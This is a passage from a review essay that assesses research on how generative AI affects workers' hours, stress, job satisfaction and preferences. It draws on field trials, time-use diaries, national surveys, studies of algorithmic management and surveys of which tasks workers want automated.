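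The two results are compatible, because the Procter & Gamble participants did not go on to an unaided task. A clerk might enjoy drafting letters with AI and then find phone calls duller than she used to. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes over the demanding part of a task, which is often the interesting part. They also found that people felt less in control while using AI but regained that feeling when they went back to working alone, so a loss of control does not fully explain the boredom. These experiments do not show whether the boredom lasts until the next day or makes people leave their jobs.

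How an employer divides the work between people and AI probably matters too. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) compared several ways of dividing writing tasks. When people had only a passive role in the early creative stages, they could be less satisfied and the work could be worse. The strongest writers may lose the most from a passive role, which resembles what happened to Alibaba's best agents.

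### The materials scientists

The most striking result about job satisfaction came from a paper that nobody should now rely on. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an unnamed American company had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, in randomly ordered waves. According to the paper, the scientists discovered many more materials, but 82% of them became less satisfied with their work, mainly because they used their skills and creativity less.

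In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT did not publish its investigation, citing student privacy. The 82% figure therefore provides no evidence that AI makes skilled work less satisfying, and any review that counted it should remove it.

The paper seemed persuasive partly because it combined a large randomised rollout with a survey of how workers felt, a combination other studies lacked. But readers didn't know which company it described, so they couldn't ask the company or its scientists whether any of this had happened.

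Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond don't name their firm either, but there is no sign of a similar problem with their data. Ni and colleagues also found larger gains for weaker agents, at a company they do name. The turnover result from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond has less support from other studies. A finding about workers is much more reliable if at least two research teams have found it at different firms, and few findings on stress, boredom or job satisfaction meet that standard.

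### What employers hold constant

Even a well-run trial usually ends before the employer has decided what to do with the gains. Alibaba's second trial tested an AI agent that conducted some chats itself while workers supervised. It involved 647 workers and more than 680,000 chats, but lasted only 17 days, from 15 to 31 August 2024. Alibaba gave the system to everyone the next day, so there was no longer a comparison group.

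During the trial, Alibaba paid workers for each chat of the type the AI could handle, whether they handled it themselves or supervised the AI. This was fair to the workers and kept differences in pay from distorting the comparison. But once a company knows that supervising takes less effort, it has a reason to pay less for it or to expect more chats from each worker. A trial with fixed pay rules can't show whether a company will make those changes.

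Managers at the American software firm estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, and they believed that the assistant had helped some agents earn more. They also said that firms commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them, so an agent could end up working faster for the same bonus. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond calculate that the firm could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work, but they had no data on pay or on whether the firm cut staff. Bargaining power largely determines who gets such gains, but trials don't usually study it.

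The tasks are also simpler than most jobs. In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues rated tasks on the knowledge and context they require, how clear the goal is and how much they depend on other tasks. They found that more than 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Productivity gains were around 20% to 60% in controlled experiments and 15% to 30% in field experiments, and generally lower in studies of ordinary adoption.

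Experiments with simple tasks may be even more misleading about workers than about output. A person who spends 20 minutes writing an advertisement with AI has no colleagues waiting for it and no responsibility for mistakes that appear a month later. In a real job, these pressures may be the main sources of stress.

Employers also choose whether to host a trial. A firm that expects a tool to make its staff miserable is unlikely to invite researchers in, and one with bad labour relations may not want them asking questions. The results therefore probably come from better-than-average employers, though nobody has measured how much better. The systems tested are also old. The Alibaba trial published in 2026 tested a 2024 system, and the turnover result concerns a tool built on GPT-3. Workers who supervise today's much more capable agents may have different experiences.

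### Cheap additions

Researchers could learn much more about workers from the trials that companies already run. The software that times each chat could also record how many chats a worker has open at once, how long the gaps between chats are, and how often people work in the evening. Researchers would need workers' agreement and should not share individual records with managers, or the trial becomes another form of monitoring.

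Payroll departments could add each worker's pay, bonus and target to the data every month. Researchers could give both groups the same survey before and after the trial, taking a few minutes each time, with questions about time pressure, mental effort and exhaustion. Following Wu and colleagues, they should also ask how people feel about the work they still do without AI. They could test skill by switching the tool off for an hour and comparing people's work with their work from before they had it.

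The most useful addition, and perhaps the least expensive, is to keep the list of who won the lottery. A year later, the employer could check which people on it had quit, been dismissed or been promoted. If everyone else got the tool soon after the trial, researchers might learn little, because they would be comparing people who had used it for slightly different lengths of time. They would have a much better chance of finding out whether the tool changed anyone's career if the employer waited six months before extending access.

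## Time diaries and surveys of hours, pressure and health

Researchers mostly use surveys to study whether AI is changing hours, pressure and health across a whole workforce, which workplace trials can't show. The results conflict. American time diaries suggest that people in occupations exposed to AI are working longer. Korean workers report that AI saves them time and that they spend some of it on breaks. German survey data show no sizeable harm to workers' wellbeing.

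### American time diaries

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used the American Time Use Survey, in which government interviewers ask people to account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. People can probably remember yesterday better than they can estimate their usual week. The researchers multiplied each person's daily hours by seven to get a weekly figure. They left out the technology industry to focus on industries that use AI rather than invent it. The 124,385 people in their sample, interviewed between 2004 and 2023, averaged 35.2 hours of work and 55.3 hours of leisure a week.

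The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI, so the researchers had to rely on the exposure of people's occupations. To study ChatGPT's release, they took existing scores of how much it could help with each occupation's tasks. For the full two decades, they made their own scores from about 9,000 highly cited AI patents. A GPT model rated from 1 to 10 how closely each patent matched an occupation's tasks in O*NET, and the researchers added up the ratings:

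exposure = sum of an occupation's ratings for AI patents from the past five years

The researchers ranked occupations by exposure and compared one at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th. Between 2022 and 2023, weekly work rose 3.75 hours more in the more exposed occupation, and weekly leisure fell 3.85 hours more. They had only about 8,100 diaries for those two years, so the estimate for work is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 6.6 hours. The increase appeared only in occupations where people had usually worked less than 45 hours a week.

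Over the whole period, people in the more exposed occupation worked 2.25 more hours a week. Some exposed occupations may always have had long hours, so the researchers also compared each occupation with itself over time, which roughly halved the estimate, to 1.15 hours. The leisure time that people lost was mainly for activities such as relaxing and socialising, rather than watching television or playing video games.

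These figures come from the December 2025 draft, and news accounts give different ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025), an article from Emory University's business school, where Jiang works, puts the increase at 3.5 hours for someone who moves to a job with high exposure. But each respondent gives only one interview, so the survey can't show what happens to people who change jobs.

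The 3.75-hour estimate seems too large to be the effect of ChatGPT alone. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which a third of respondents' organisations were using generative AI in 2023. Suppose the share of workers using it was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation. If only users worked longer, each of them would have to work an extra 12.5 hours a week to produce the difference:

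3.75 hours / 0.30 = 12.5 hours

People who didn't use ChatGPT might also have worked longer, for example to keep up with colleagues who did. But something else probably changed between 2022 and 2023. A comparison of two years can't show whether hours in exposed occupations were already rising.

### Three reasons for a longer day

Jiang and colleagues tested three explanations for why AI might lengthen the working day. One is that AI raises productivity, which makes an hour of work more valuable and gives both employers and workers a reason to add hours. The researchers used the GPT model to classify each patent by whether it would help people in an occupation or replace them. People in occupations that the patents mostly helped worked 2.8 hours a week longer than people in occupations that the patents helped less, and their hourly pay was higher.

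Another explanation is that monitoring software lets an employer reward effort more precisely, which may lead people to put in more. The researchers looked at 65 occupations that people could do from home when the pandemic began in 2020. Afterwards, employees in occupations more exposed to AI surveillance worked 2.2 hours a week longer, relative to those in less exposed ones. Self-employed people, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such increase. This makes monitoring the most convincing of the three explanations, although only about 10% of respondents were self-employed and the researchers didn't know which employers had installed surveillance software.

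The last explanation for the longer hours is weak bargaining power. Workers who could easily find another job can take some of the gains from AI as free time. Where employers had to compete harder for staff, the increase in weekly hours was 0.75 or 2.9 hours smaller, depending on how the researchers measured competition.

They also searched 2.6 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, for signs that workers were worse off. Workers in more exposed occupations made about 9% more complaints about surveillance. Their overall satisfaction was 0.026 points lower on a five-point scale, a difference too small for most people to notice.

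### Saved time in South Korea

Suh and Oh (2026), two researchers at South Korea's central bank, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Of these workers, 37% had used generative AI for work in the previous week. These users reported how it had changed the time they spent on each of their main tasks and how much they produced.

AI users reported working 3.8% less on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half reported saving little or no time, and a few said AI had made their work take longer. The average saving across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4%.

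People who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008). Users also spent a larger share of their time at work on leisure, by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as leisure on the job.

Their figures seem to support a weaker conclusion. In a 40-hour week, 1.3 percentage points is about 31 minutes, much less than the hour and a half that users reported saving. Users may have spent some of the remaining time on other tasks or finished work earlier, but the near-zero correlation can't show which.

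The results on satisfaction are mixed. People who saved more time tended to report a bigger rise in job satisfaction, even after the researchers allowed for changes in output. But the average saving corresponds to a rise of only about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5. In some occupations AI left people with a larger share of work they found fulfilling, and in others a smaller one. Relatively few workers reported a clear improvement when the researchers considered time and tasks together.

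An extra half hour of rest could matter a lot to someone with a tiring job, although it would not appear in productivity statistics.

These findings all depend on workers' estimates. The American clinicians in the scribe pilot thought they saved more time than their computer logs seemed to show, and the Korean workers may have overestimated their savings too.

### Health and satisfaction

*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, Konig and Stella, 2025) uses a German survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly between 2000 and 2020. It compares workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after the technology became widely available. The two groups' wellbeing and health had followed similar trends beforehand. The researchers found no sizeable harm to the more exposed workers' wellbeing or mental health afterwards. These workers' physical health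 may have improved slightly, possibly because their work had become less physically demanding.

An earlier version of the study, which the labour economics institute IZA featured on its website, found that exposed workers became less satisfied with their jobs and lives. The result on satisfaction therefore seems to depend on how the researchers measured exposure.

Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, analysed a 2023 survey in which Finland's statistics agency asked employees about their own use of AI. The survey had 5,742 respondents, a response rate of 71%. They found no consistent link between using AI and job satisfaction, but people who used it were more engaged, meaning they felt more enthusiastic and energetic at work. Only about 9% of employees used AI in their own work, and fewer than 2% said it was definitely an essential part of their job, so the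 survey could easily have missed a moderate effect on heavy users.

A US government survey from March 2026 included many more users. In *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress, loneliness, and life satisfaction*, Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 6,238 employed adults, 52% of whom (after weighting) had used AI at work. They counted how many of 11 kinds of task each person had used AI for. People who used it for more tasks were slightly more satisfied with life, by 0.11 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation in the number of tasks. They were also 13% more likely to be lonely. The researchers found no significant link with psychological distress.

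AI might make people lonely by answering questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague. Or people who already work alone might turn to AI more. Bather and colleagues adjusted for how often people worked from home, but they interviewed each person only once, so they can't tell whether the AI use or the loneliness came first.

### How the studies can disagree

Exposed workers and AI users are different groups. Suppose AI saves each user in an office an hour a week, and the manager responds by giving everyone two more hours of work. Users now work an hour longer, and non-users two hours longer. Comparing users with non-users would show that AI saves an hour, while comparing the office with an unexposed occupation would show that hours had risen. Both findings would be correct, and the Korean and American results could differ for this reason.

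AI users also tend to be better off. In the US government survey, 42% of users had a household income of at least $150,000, compared with 17% of non-users. Bather and colleagues adjusted for income and education, but people who use AI may also have more interesting jobs or kinder managers, which are harder to adjust for. Measures of occupational exposure avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on whether a worker chooses to use AI, but they count a clerk who has never used it as exposed.

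The German researchers also followed the same people over time, so they could see how an individual's health changed. The American diaries come from different people each year, which means an occupation's average hours can rise because part-time workers have left, even though nobody there is working longer.

The studies also cover different years and technologies. The German data end in 2020, before most people had heard of generative AI, and the American diaries end in 2023. The Korean survey dates from 2025, when many workers had more experience with the tools. Technology that makes factory work less strenuous could improve health, while a chatbot that lets a clerk answer twice as many letters could exhaust her.

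Similar data can produce opposite results. Bryson and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Chen and co-authors that combined Glassdoor reviews, patents and descriptions of occupations' tasks, as Jiang's team did, but found that exposed workers were generally more satisfied. Findings on satisfaction from Glassdoor therefore seem too fragile to rely on.

### Software that manages people

Algorithmic management can set the pace of work, whereas a chatbot leaves workers some control over it. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The managers reported whether their firms had any of 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, including tools that assign shifts, measure working speed and penalise poor performance.

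In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one of these tools, and more than three-quarters said they had ten or more. The share reporting at least one averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

The OECD's definition is broad enough to include software that only collects data about workers, even if it doesn't use AI, so an electronic time clock would probably count. Tools for evaluating workers were much less common in the four European countries, at 35%.

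Other surveys give very different figures. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) cites one survey in which only 14.5% of firms used algorithmic management and another with an average of 51.3%. The surveys differ in their definitions, wording and respondents.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) surveyed workers, rather than managers, in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025. JRC's *Data from the AIM-WORK survey* (2025) gives the main results, and Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports more of the figures. Software automatically allocates working time for 24% of EU workers, and employers monitor the calls or emails of 12%. Monitoring is much more common among people who find work through online platforms. In a survey described in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters of these platform workers reported constant time tracking and half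 reported screen monitoring by software.

Managers may know what software the firm has bought without knowing how tired it makes people. Workers know how tired they are, but may not know that software is ranking them.

Still, 27% of the managers who used these tools thought the tools didn't adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. The figure is striking because managers might be expected to defend their own systems, but it doesn't measure how many workers became ill.

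Managers' answers about consultation also need to be read with care. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of firms claimed to consult workers about the software but mainly consulted managers. It also cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have real influence over company decisions.

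There is less evidence on how this software affects health. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 EU employees, found that those more exposed to AI had slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. But its measure of exposure combined AI systems with automatic work allocation and tracking, so the study can't show which of these, if any, caused harm.

### Who answers and who pays

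A survey can mislead if the people who answer it differ from those who don't. Suppose 30 of the 90 clerks who kept their jobs at the claims office are exhausted. All 90 receive an online survey, but only 10 of the exhausted clerks find time to answer, compared with 40 of the other 60. The exhaustion rate among respondents is then 20%, when the rate among all the clerks is 33%. Weighting the answers by age and gender won't fix this if the exhausted clerks are close to the others in age and gender.

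Opt-in surveys are particularly vulnerable to bias because anyone can choose to join. Glassdoor has a similar problem because people decide whether to review their employer. In a probability sample, researchers choose people at random, so they at least know whom they tried to reach. The market research company Ipsos recruits its American panel by picking home addresses at random, and gives a tablet and an internet connection to people who have no internet access.

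The Korean survey drew its sample from a research company's web panel and matched it to the national workforce by occupation, age and gender. Its stated sampling error of 1.32 percentage points is what a simple random sample of 5,512 people would have. That figure doesn't account for the fact that people on a web panel may be keener on new software than other Koreans.

Some research also comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Korn Ferry's *Doing Less, Doing More?* describes a study by ActivTrak, which sells software for analysing what employees do. The study followed 10,584 workers for six months before and six months after they adopted AI. Time spent on email, collaboration and every other measured category of work increased, while average time in focused work fell by 9%.

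The logs are useful because they don't depend on anyone's memory, and the result fits what Berkeley researchers observed inside one company. But ActivTrak could gain customers among employers worried about lost focus, and Korn Ferry is a consultancy whose head of AI strategy says saving time requires redesigning jobs. Researchers without such interests should check the figures, preferably by comparing workers who had adopted AI with similar workers who had not yet done so.

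Surveys of employees also miss people who have lost their jobs. An Ipsos survey for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive American advocacy group, avoided this by including jobseekers. In the resulting *AI at Work* (2026), 41% of unemployed respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of employed ones. Only about 220 respondents had no job, so the 41% could easily be off by seven points, but the difference between the two groups is probably real. Some unemployed respondents may have blamed AI for a job loss that had other causes.

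Including unemployed people raised the overall figure by only one point, to 28%, because they are a small part of the workforce. Researchers who want to know what happens to people who lose their jobs have to report unemployed people's answers separately.

### Expecting harm and experiencing it

Ipsos surveyed 1,533 Americans in June 2026, and Groundwork published its summary in August. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reported the most pessimistic result, but the headline misdescribes the question. The questionnaire in Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) shows that people were much less pessimistic about their own jobs than about workplaces in general:

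| What Ipsos asked about | Period | Better or positive | Worse or negative | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces across the US economy | Future | 30% | 67% | Not offered |
| Respondent's own job (employed people only) | Future | 34% | 30% | 34% |
| Respondent's line of work | Present | 36% | 28% | 34% |

Thirty percent were pessimistic about their own jobs: 6% expected AI to replace them, 12% expected it to make some tasks harder, and 12% expected less fulfilling work.

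People may really believe that AI will harm others more than themselves, but the questions were also worded differently. For the economy as a whole, respondents had to choose between two statements and could not answer that AI would make no difference. The negative statement combined job losses with greater pressure to be productive, so someone who expected only one of these would probably still have chosen it.

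None of the published questions measured anyone's hours, pace of work or health. Groundwork's title, *AI at Work: Gains at the Top, Pressure for Everyone Else*, therefore goes further than its evidence. Only the question about the whole economy mentioned pressure, and Groundwork reports that people gave similar answers regardless of income. The evidence for "gains at the top" is better, though it is also about expectations. Among college graduates, 46% expected AI to improve their own jobs, compared with 19% of people with only a high school education.

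In an Ipsos survey, about 29% of employed people used AI at work at least a few times a week, and 36% never did. Among those who used it at least a few times a month, 14% did so only or mostly because their employer required it.

*One in five workers delegate work to AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, asked workers whether AI now did all or nearly all of a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said this had happened with at least one of ten tasks, most often data analysis. This question is closer to what researchers need because respondents could answer from experience, without making a forecast. However, they might not know whether the coworker or contractor had found other work.

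Researchers can also check whether workers' fears come true. Bryson and colleagues linked answers from a 2018 Finnish survey to official registers. Workers who feared that technology would replace their work were no more likely than others to change occupation, return to education or lose their jobs in the following years. But most of those years came before ChatGPT, and Finland has strong protections for workers, so today's fears in other countries could prove more accurate.

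## Surveys of what workers want from work and from AI

Researchers can't tell what workers want from AI by asking what they expect it to do. A translator may be sure that AI will take over her drafting and hate the idea, while a payroll clerk may want software that corrects pay errors but doubt that it will ever work. Exposure scores measure only what AI can do, so researchers have to ask workers separately what they want it to do.

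### Desire and capability

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) measured both for 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a task with several steps. Between January and May 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,500 workers about computer-based tasks from O*NET that were part of the workers' own jobs.

Workers began by describing their work aloud in a short recorded interview. For each task, they then rated how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed it, leaving salary aside. The main question came next and asked how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Workers were thus meant to set aside their doubts about the technology. Separately, 52 AI researchers and engineers rated how far current agents could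 automate each task.

Workers' average rating of how much they wanted a task automated was above 3 for 46% of tasks. Their most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of favourable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation might make them lose their jobs. The tasks they most wanted automated were mostly keeping records, files and backups. In arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks had an average rating above 3.

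What workers wanted had little to do with what experts thought possible (the correlation was 0.17). Shao and colleagues combined the two ratings to sort tasks into four zones, shown here with the share of tasks in each:

| | Agents are capable | Agents are not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want automation** | "Green Light": 43% | "R&D Opportunity": 13% |
| **Workers don't want it** | "Red Light": 32% | "Low Priority": 13% |

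Graphic designers gave the task of creating designs, concepts and sample layouts an average rating of 1.78, so they clearly want to keep it. As a hypothetical example, if experts rated agents' capability at this task at 2 out of 5 in early 2025, the task would be Low Priority. If better models raised the capability rating to 4 a year later, the task would move to the Red Light zone, even if the designers' ratings stayed the same.

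"Low Priority" is therefore a misleading name for tasks like this one, because workers and employers may come into conflict over them as soon as the technology improves. Capability ratings from early 2025 are already old. Workers' preferences can change too, though it's harder to say in which direction. After six months with a good layout tool, a designer might be glad to hand over the sample layouts, or she might find that she misses making them.

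### How much human involvement

Shao and colleagues also wanted to measure the options between automating a task and leaving it alone. They devised the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

- **H1:** the AI handles the task on its own.
- **H2:** the AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- **H3:** the person and the AI are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone.
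- **H4:** the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- **H5:** the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks and the same level for 27%. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 most often. The researchers conclude that workers generally want more human agency than the technology requires, which could cause friction as AI improves.

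The wording of the question makes this conclusion doubtful. Workers rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much they wanted, so some may simply have expected the AI to make mistakes. In the recorded interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability and 23% feared for their jobs. If doubts about reliability explain most of the gap, it should shrink as workers see AI do the tasks well, but better AI won't close it if people want to do the work themselves.

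### Five people's opinion of a task

The ratings are also much less reliable for single tasks than for broad groups of tasks. Shao and colleagues found that, after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how much workers wanted automation. The rest came from differences between people rating the same task and from random error.

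Averaging helps, but the workers gave about 7,000 ratings in total, so the average task had at most about eight. With eight raters, the share of the variation between tasks' averages that reflects the tasks themselves would be roughly:

0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254/8) ≈ 0.30

Here 0.066 is the variance between tasks and 1.254 is the variance between ratings of the same task. The other 70% would depend on which workers answered. Tax preparers gave "scheduling appointments with clients" the maximum rating of 5.00, but another small group of tax preparers might well have given it a 4 or a 3.

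The researchers repeated the analysis on 238 tasks on which raters agreed and whose average ratings were far from the middle, and the figure rose from 5% to about 40%. Selecting tasks this way tends to raise the figure even when the agreement is due to chance. The share of tasks in each zone hardly changed, which is more reassuring. It seems safe to conclude that workers would rather give up record-keeping than creative work, but not that a particular task belongs in a particular zone.

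Shao and colleagues also matched the tasks with companies backed by Y Combinator, an American investor in start-ups. Tasks in the Red Light and Low Priority zones accounted for 41% of the matches and 44% of all the tasks. Shao and colleagues call the 41% a critical mismatch, but it is about what would be expected if founders ignored workers' wishes. It may be fair to criticise founders for ignoring those wishes, but they don't seem to be singling out the work people want to keep.

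### Happiness, freedom and exposure

People may want to keep a task for many reasons, including habit and fear of dismissal. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked more directly what tasks mean to the people who do them. They recruited 202 American workers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had them rate 171 tasks they knew well. At least three people rated each task. The 33 questions included whether a task felt pointless, gave workers freedom in how to do it, made them happy, and helped them build relationships.

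The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the part of workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They compared 3,179 computer-based tasks that were likely to be exposed to AI, according to an index of AI patents, with 2,349 that were unlikely to be.

Seven of the 33 ratings differed between more and less exposed tasks by at least a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful difference. The exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, and lower on emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. Producing an art director's first layouts is exposed work, for example, while counselling a student with tangled academic and personal problems is much less exposed. Ratings of how pointless the work was did not differ meaningfully, so there was no evidence in the patents that AI was aimed mainly at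 tasks people find useless.

Ranjit and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to guess what makes people happy, which is an odd way to study workers' experience. They defended the method by showing that agreement between raters rose by 0.108 when they added GPT-4o's ratings to the human ones. But agreement also rose by 0.079 when they shuffled GPT-4o's ratings among the tasks, so most of the improvement did not come from the model understanding the work.

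As a better check, the researchers repeated the comparison with human ratings only. Six of the seven differences held up, including those for happiness and freedom, but the one for creativity did not. The results for happiness and freedom also fit Yu's finding that workers in exposed occupations tend to have more discretion, although both studies draw on O*NET.

Ranjit and colleagues say that a central risk of AI is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't measure anyone's morale before and after AI arrived. Even if a designer's most creative tasks are exposed to AI, she might use it only to resize images and come up with the ideas herself. The researchers suggest that software should let workers mark the stages they want to do on their own.

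They also asked 197 developers, people in software and other technical jobs, what an AI system for the same tasks should be like. Workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers leaned towards polite, strict and imaginative ones. The two groups differed most on whether a system should be straightforward or polite. An engineer looking for a fault, for example, probably wants a short checklist more than politeness. The developers were also recruited through Prolific, so they may not be the people who design the tools that other workers use.

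### What it would take to leave a job

People who value their work for more than the money also suffer a non-financial loss when AI takes it over. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, tried to quantify this loss by surveying 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, supported the survey, and Jacobs works both there and at the University of Oxford.

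Of those surveyed, 81% said they were satisfied with their job. Jacobs had workers rate the importance of eight features of work and sorted most of the workers by the kind of feature they rated highest. A third were motivated intrinsically, by purpose, learning or contributing to society. Another 26% were motivated mainly by pay and benefits, 23% by community and 17% by status. The proportions were similar for people on low and high incomes.

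These categories understate the importance of money. About a third of the workers Jacobs classified rated two or three kinds of feature equally highly, and Jacobs assigned each of these workers to whichever kind fewer people rated so highly. Someone who gave both pay and purpose the top rating therefore counted as motivated by purpose.

Jacobs then asked workers whether they would quit their job for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary, keeping benefits such as healthcare and pensions. If they refused, the offer rose by ten percentage points at a time, up to 120%. A slight majority would leave for 80% or less, and about 75% would leave for their full salary, while a fifth refused even 120%.

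In Jacobs's model, the income a person needs in order to leave is:

income needed = current pay + value of the job beyond pay − value of what they would gain outside it

Suppose two clerks each earn $40,000 a year and both lose their jobs. One would have left for 70% of her salary, and the other had refused 120%. A study of lost pay would record a $40,000 loss for both, but by their own valuations the first has lost the equivalent of $28,000 a year and the second more than $48,000. If the government replaced their full salaries, the first would be $12,000 a year better off than she was in her job, and the second would still be at least $8,000 worse off.

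Jacobs concludes that a basic income might be necessary but could fail to compensate people for what they lose. That seems right for the fifth of people who refused every offer. But the same figures suggest that losing a job would leave most of the others worse off by less than the pay they lost, because they would give up some income to be free of the job.

There are reasons to doubt that conclusion too. People who choose to leave with a guaranteed income keep their dignity and face no uncertainty, unlike people whose employer dismisses them. People who accepted the offer could also take another job. In a separate question about being made redundant with a basic income, 55% of status-driven workers, the group willing to leave for the least, said they would look for other paid work or start a business. The auction therefore measures how attached people are to their current job, which may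 differ from how much they value working at all. Because offers started at 60%, the auction can't show how many people would have left for less.

A worker's motivation doesn't help much in predicting how much money it would take for her to leave. Among intrinsically motivated workers, 23% refused every offer, compared with 14% of those motivated by pay. But after Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and other differences, the intrinsically motivated workers needed only about two to six percentage points more of their salary to leave, or roughly $1,100 to $3,500 a year on a salary of $60,000.

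### Imagined choices

*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey of American adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 70% of workers called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. This is compatible with most of Jacobs's respondents being willing to leave their jobs if they still received their full salary, since people can find their work meaningful and still prefer to be paid for not doing it. Jacobs's question is better because it makes people weigh work against something else they want, while the Elon question involves no trade-off. But Jacobs's offer was hypothetical, and people might answer differently if they actually had to resign.

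Researchers could instead observe what workers do when they have a real choice, as Alibaba's agents had when deciding whether to use the AI's drafts. Even this evidence is imperfect, because workers often use tools they wouldn't choose. In the Elon survey, 30% of those who used language models at work said their employer's expectations were an extremely or very important reason for doing so.

People can also only judge a future they can imagine. For *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 people in early 2024 about how AI might change their jobs. Software workers and doctors expected better working hours but feared losing status, because outsiders would think AI did most of their job. Restaurant and bar staff expected no improvement in their hours but thought working with AI would raise their status. The software workers used AI every day, while only two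 of the eight restaurant and bar staff had tried ChatGPT. The study is too small to show how common these views are, but it suggests that familiarity with AI affects them.

Workers may also lower their demands to match what they expect to get. Jacobs found that people who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept a smaller guaranteed income to leave their jobs. These people may be more pessimistic in general, or they may have decided to take the income while they could. If the second explanation is right, fear of AI makes people appear to value their jobs less than they do. National conditions could have a similar effect. Pay was the main motive for 38% of the Americans Jacobs classified and 19% of the Danes, who have a more generous safety net.

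Current workers are also a selected group. People who hated editing have mostly stopped being editors, so it isn't surprising that those who remain want to keep writing stories (their average desire to automate it was 1.60). If AI did the writing and editors only checked it, some would leave, and people who like checking might replace them. A survey ten years later could show that the new editors were content, but it wouldn't measure what the old ones had lost. Jacobs surveyed 1,128 adults who weren't working, but didn't ask them what they valued in work.

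### Conflicts with other people's wishes

Surveys of what workers want, however accurate, leave out everyone else affected by automation. In Shao's survey, tracing passengers' lost baggage was among the tasks workers least wanted to automate, with airline and other ticket clerks rating it at 1.50. The clerks may enjoy helping people, but a passenger probably wants whichever method finds the suitcase fastest. Payroll clerks were keen to automate corrections to pay (4.60), but their colleagues might prefer a person they can argue with when their wages are wrong.

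The conflict with jobseekers is harder to see because they aren't at the workplace to object. Workers with more than ten years' experience rated their desire for automation about 0.23 points higher on the five-point scale than those with one or two years, after allowing for age, income and other differences. They most often want to give up routine tasks to make time for better ones, which is reasonable. But employers have often given those tasks to beginners, who learn the job by doing them. If a firm automates the tasks its experienced staff want to give up, it could have no reason left to hire juniors.

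## Observation, interviews and diaries inside workplaces

Surveys can record what workers want from AI, but researchers usually have to spend time with workers to find out how a job changes once the software is in use. Some sit in an office for months and take notes, a method called ethnography. Others interview workers at length or ask them to keep diaries. These studies cover few people, but they can show how one change at work leads to another.

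### How the research works

A researcher who wants to observe work needs permission to enter the workplace, nearly always from the employer. Once inside, she watches people's ordinary days, including whom they ask for help, what they do while the software is running, and what they complain about in meetings. She writes up her notes soon afterwards, before she forgets the details.

Most interviews are semi-structured, meaning the researcher brings a list of topics but can follow up anything that seems important. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Because the participants came from many industries, the interviewer began by asking about each person's job, what they understood by "generative AI" and how they used it. Interviews usually lasted 50 to 60 minutes, and participants received £13 an hour.

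It helps to ask workers about a particular piece of work. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in one software organisation, asked for a recent concrete task. A claims clerk who is asked whether AI saves her time may just give her opinion of AI, but she is more likely to remember the 20 minutes she spent correcting the AI's summary if the researcher asks her to go through the last claim she handled.

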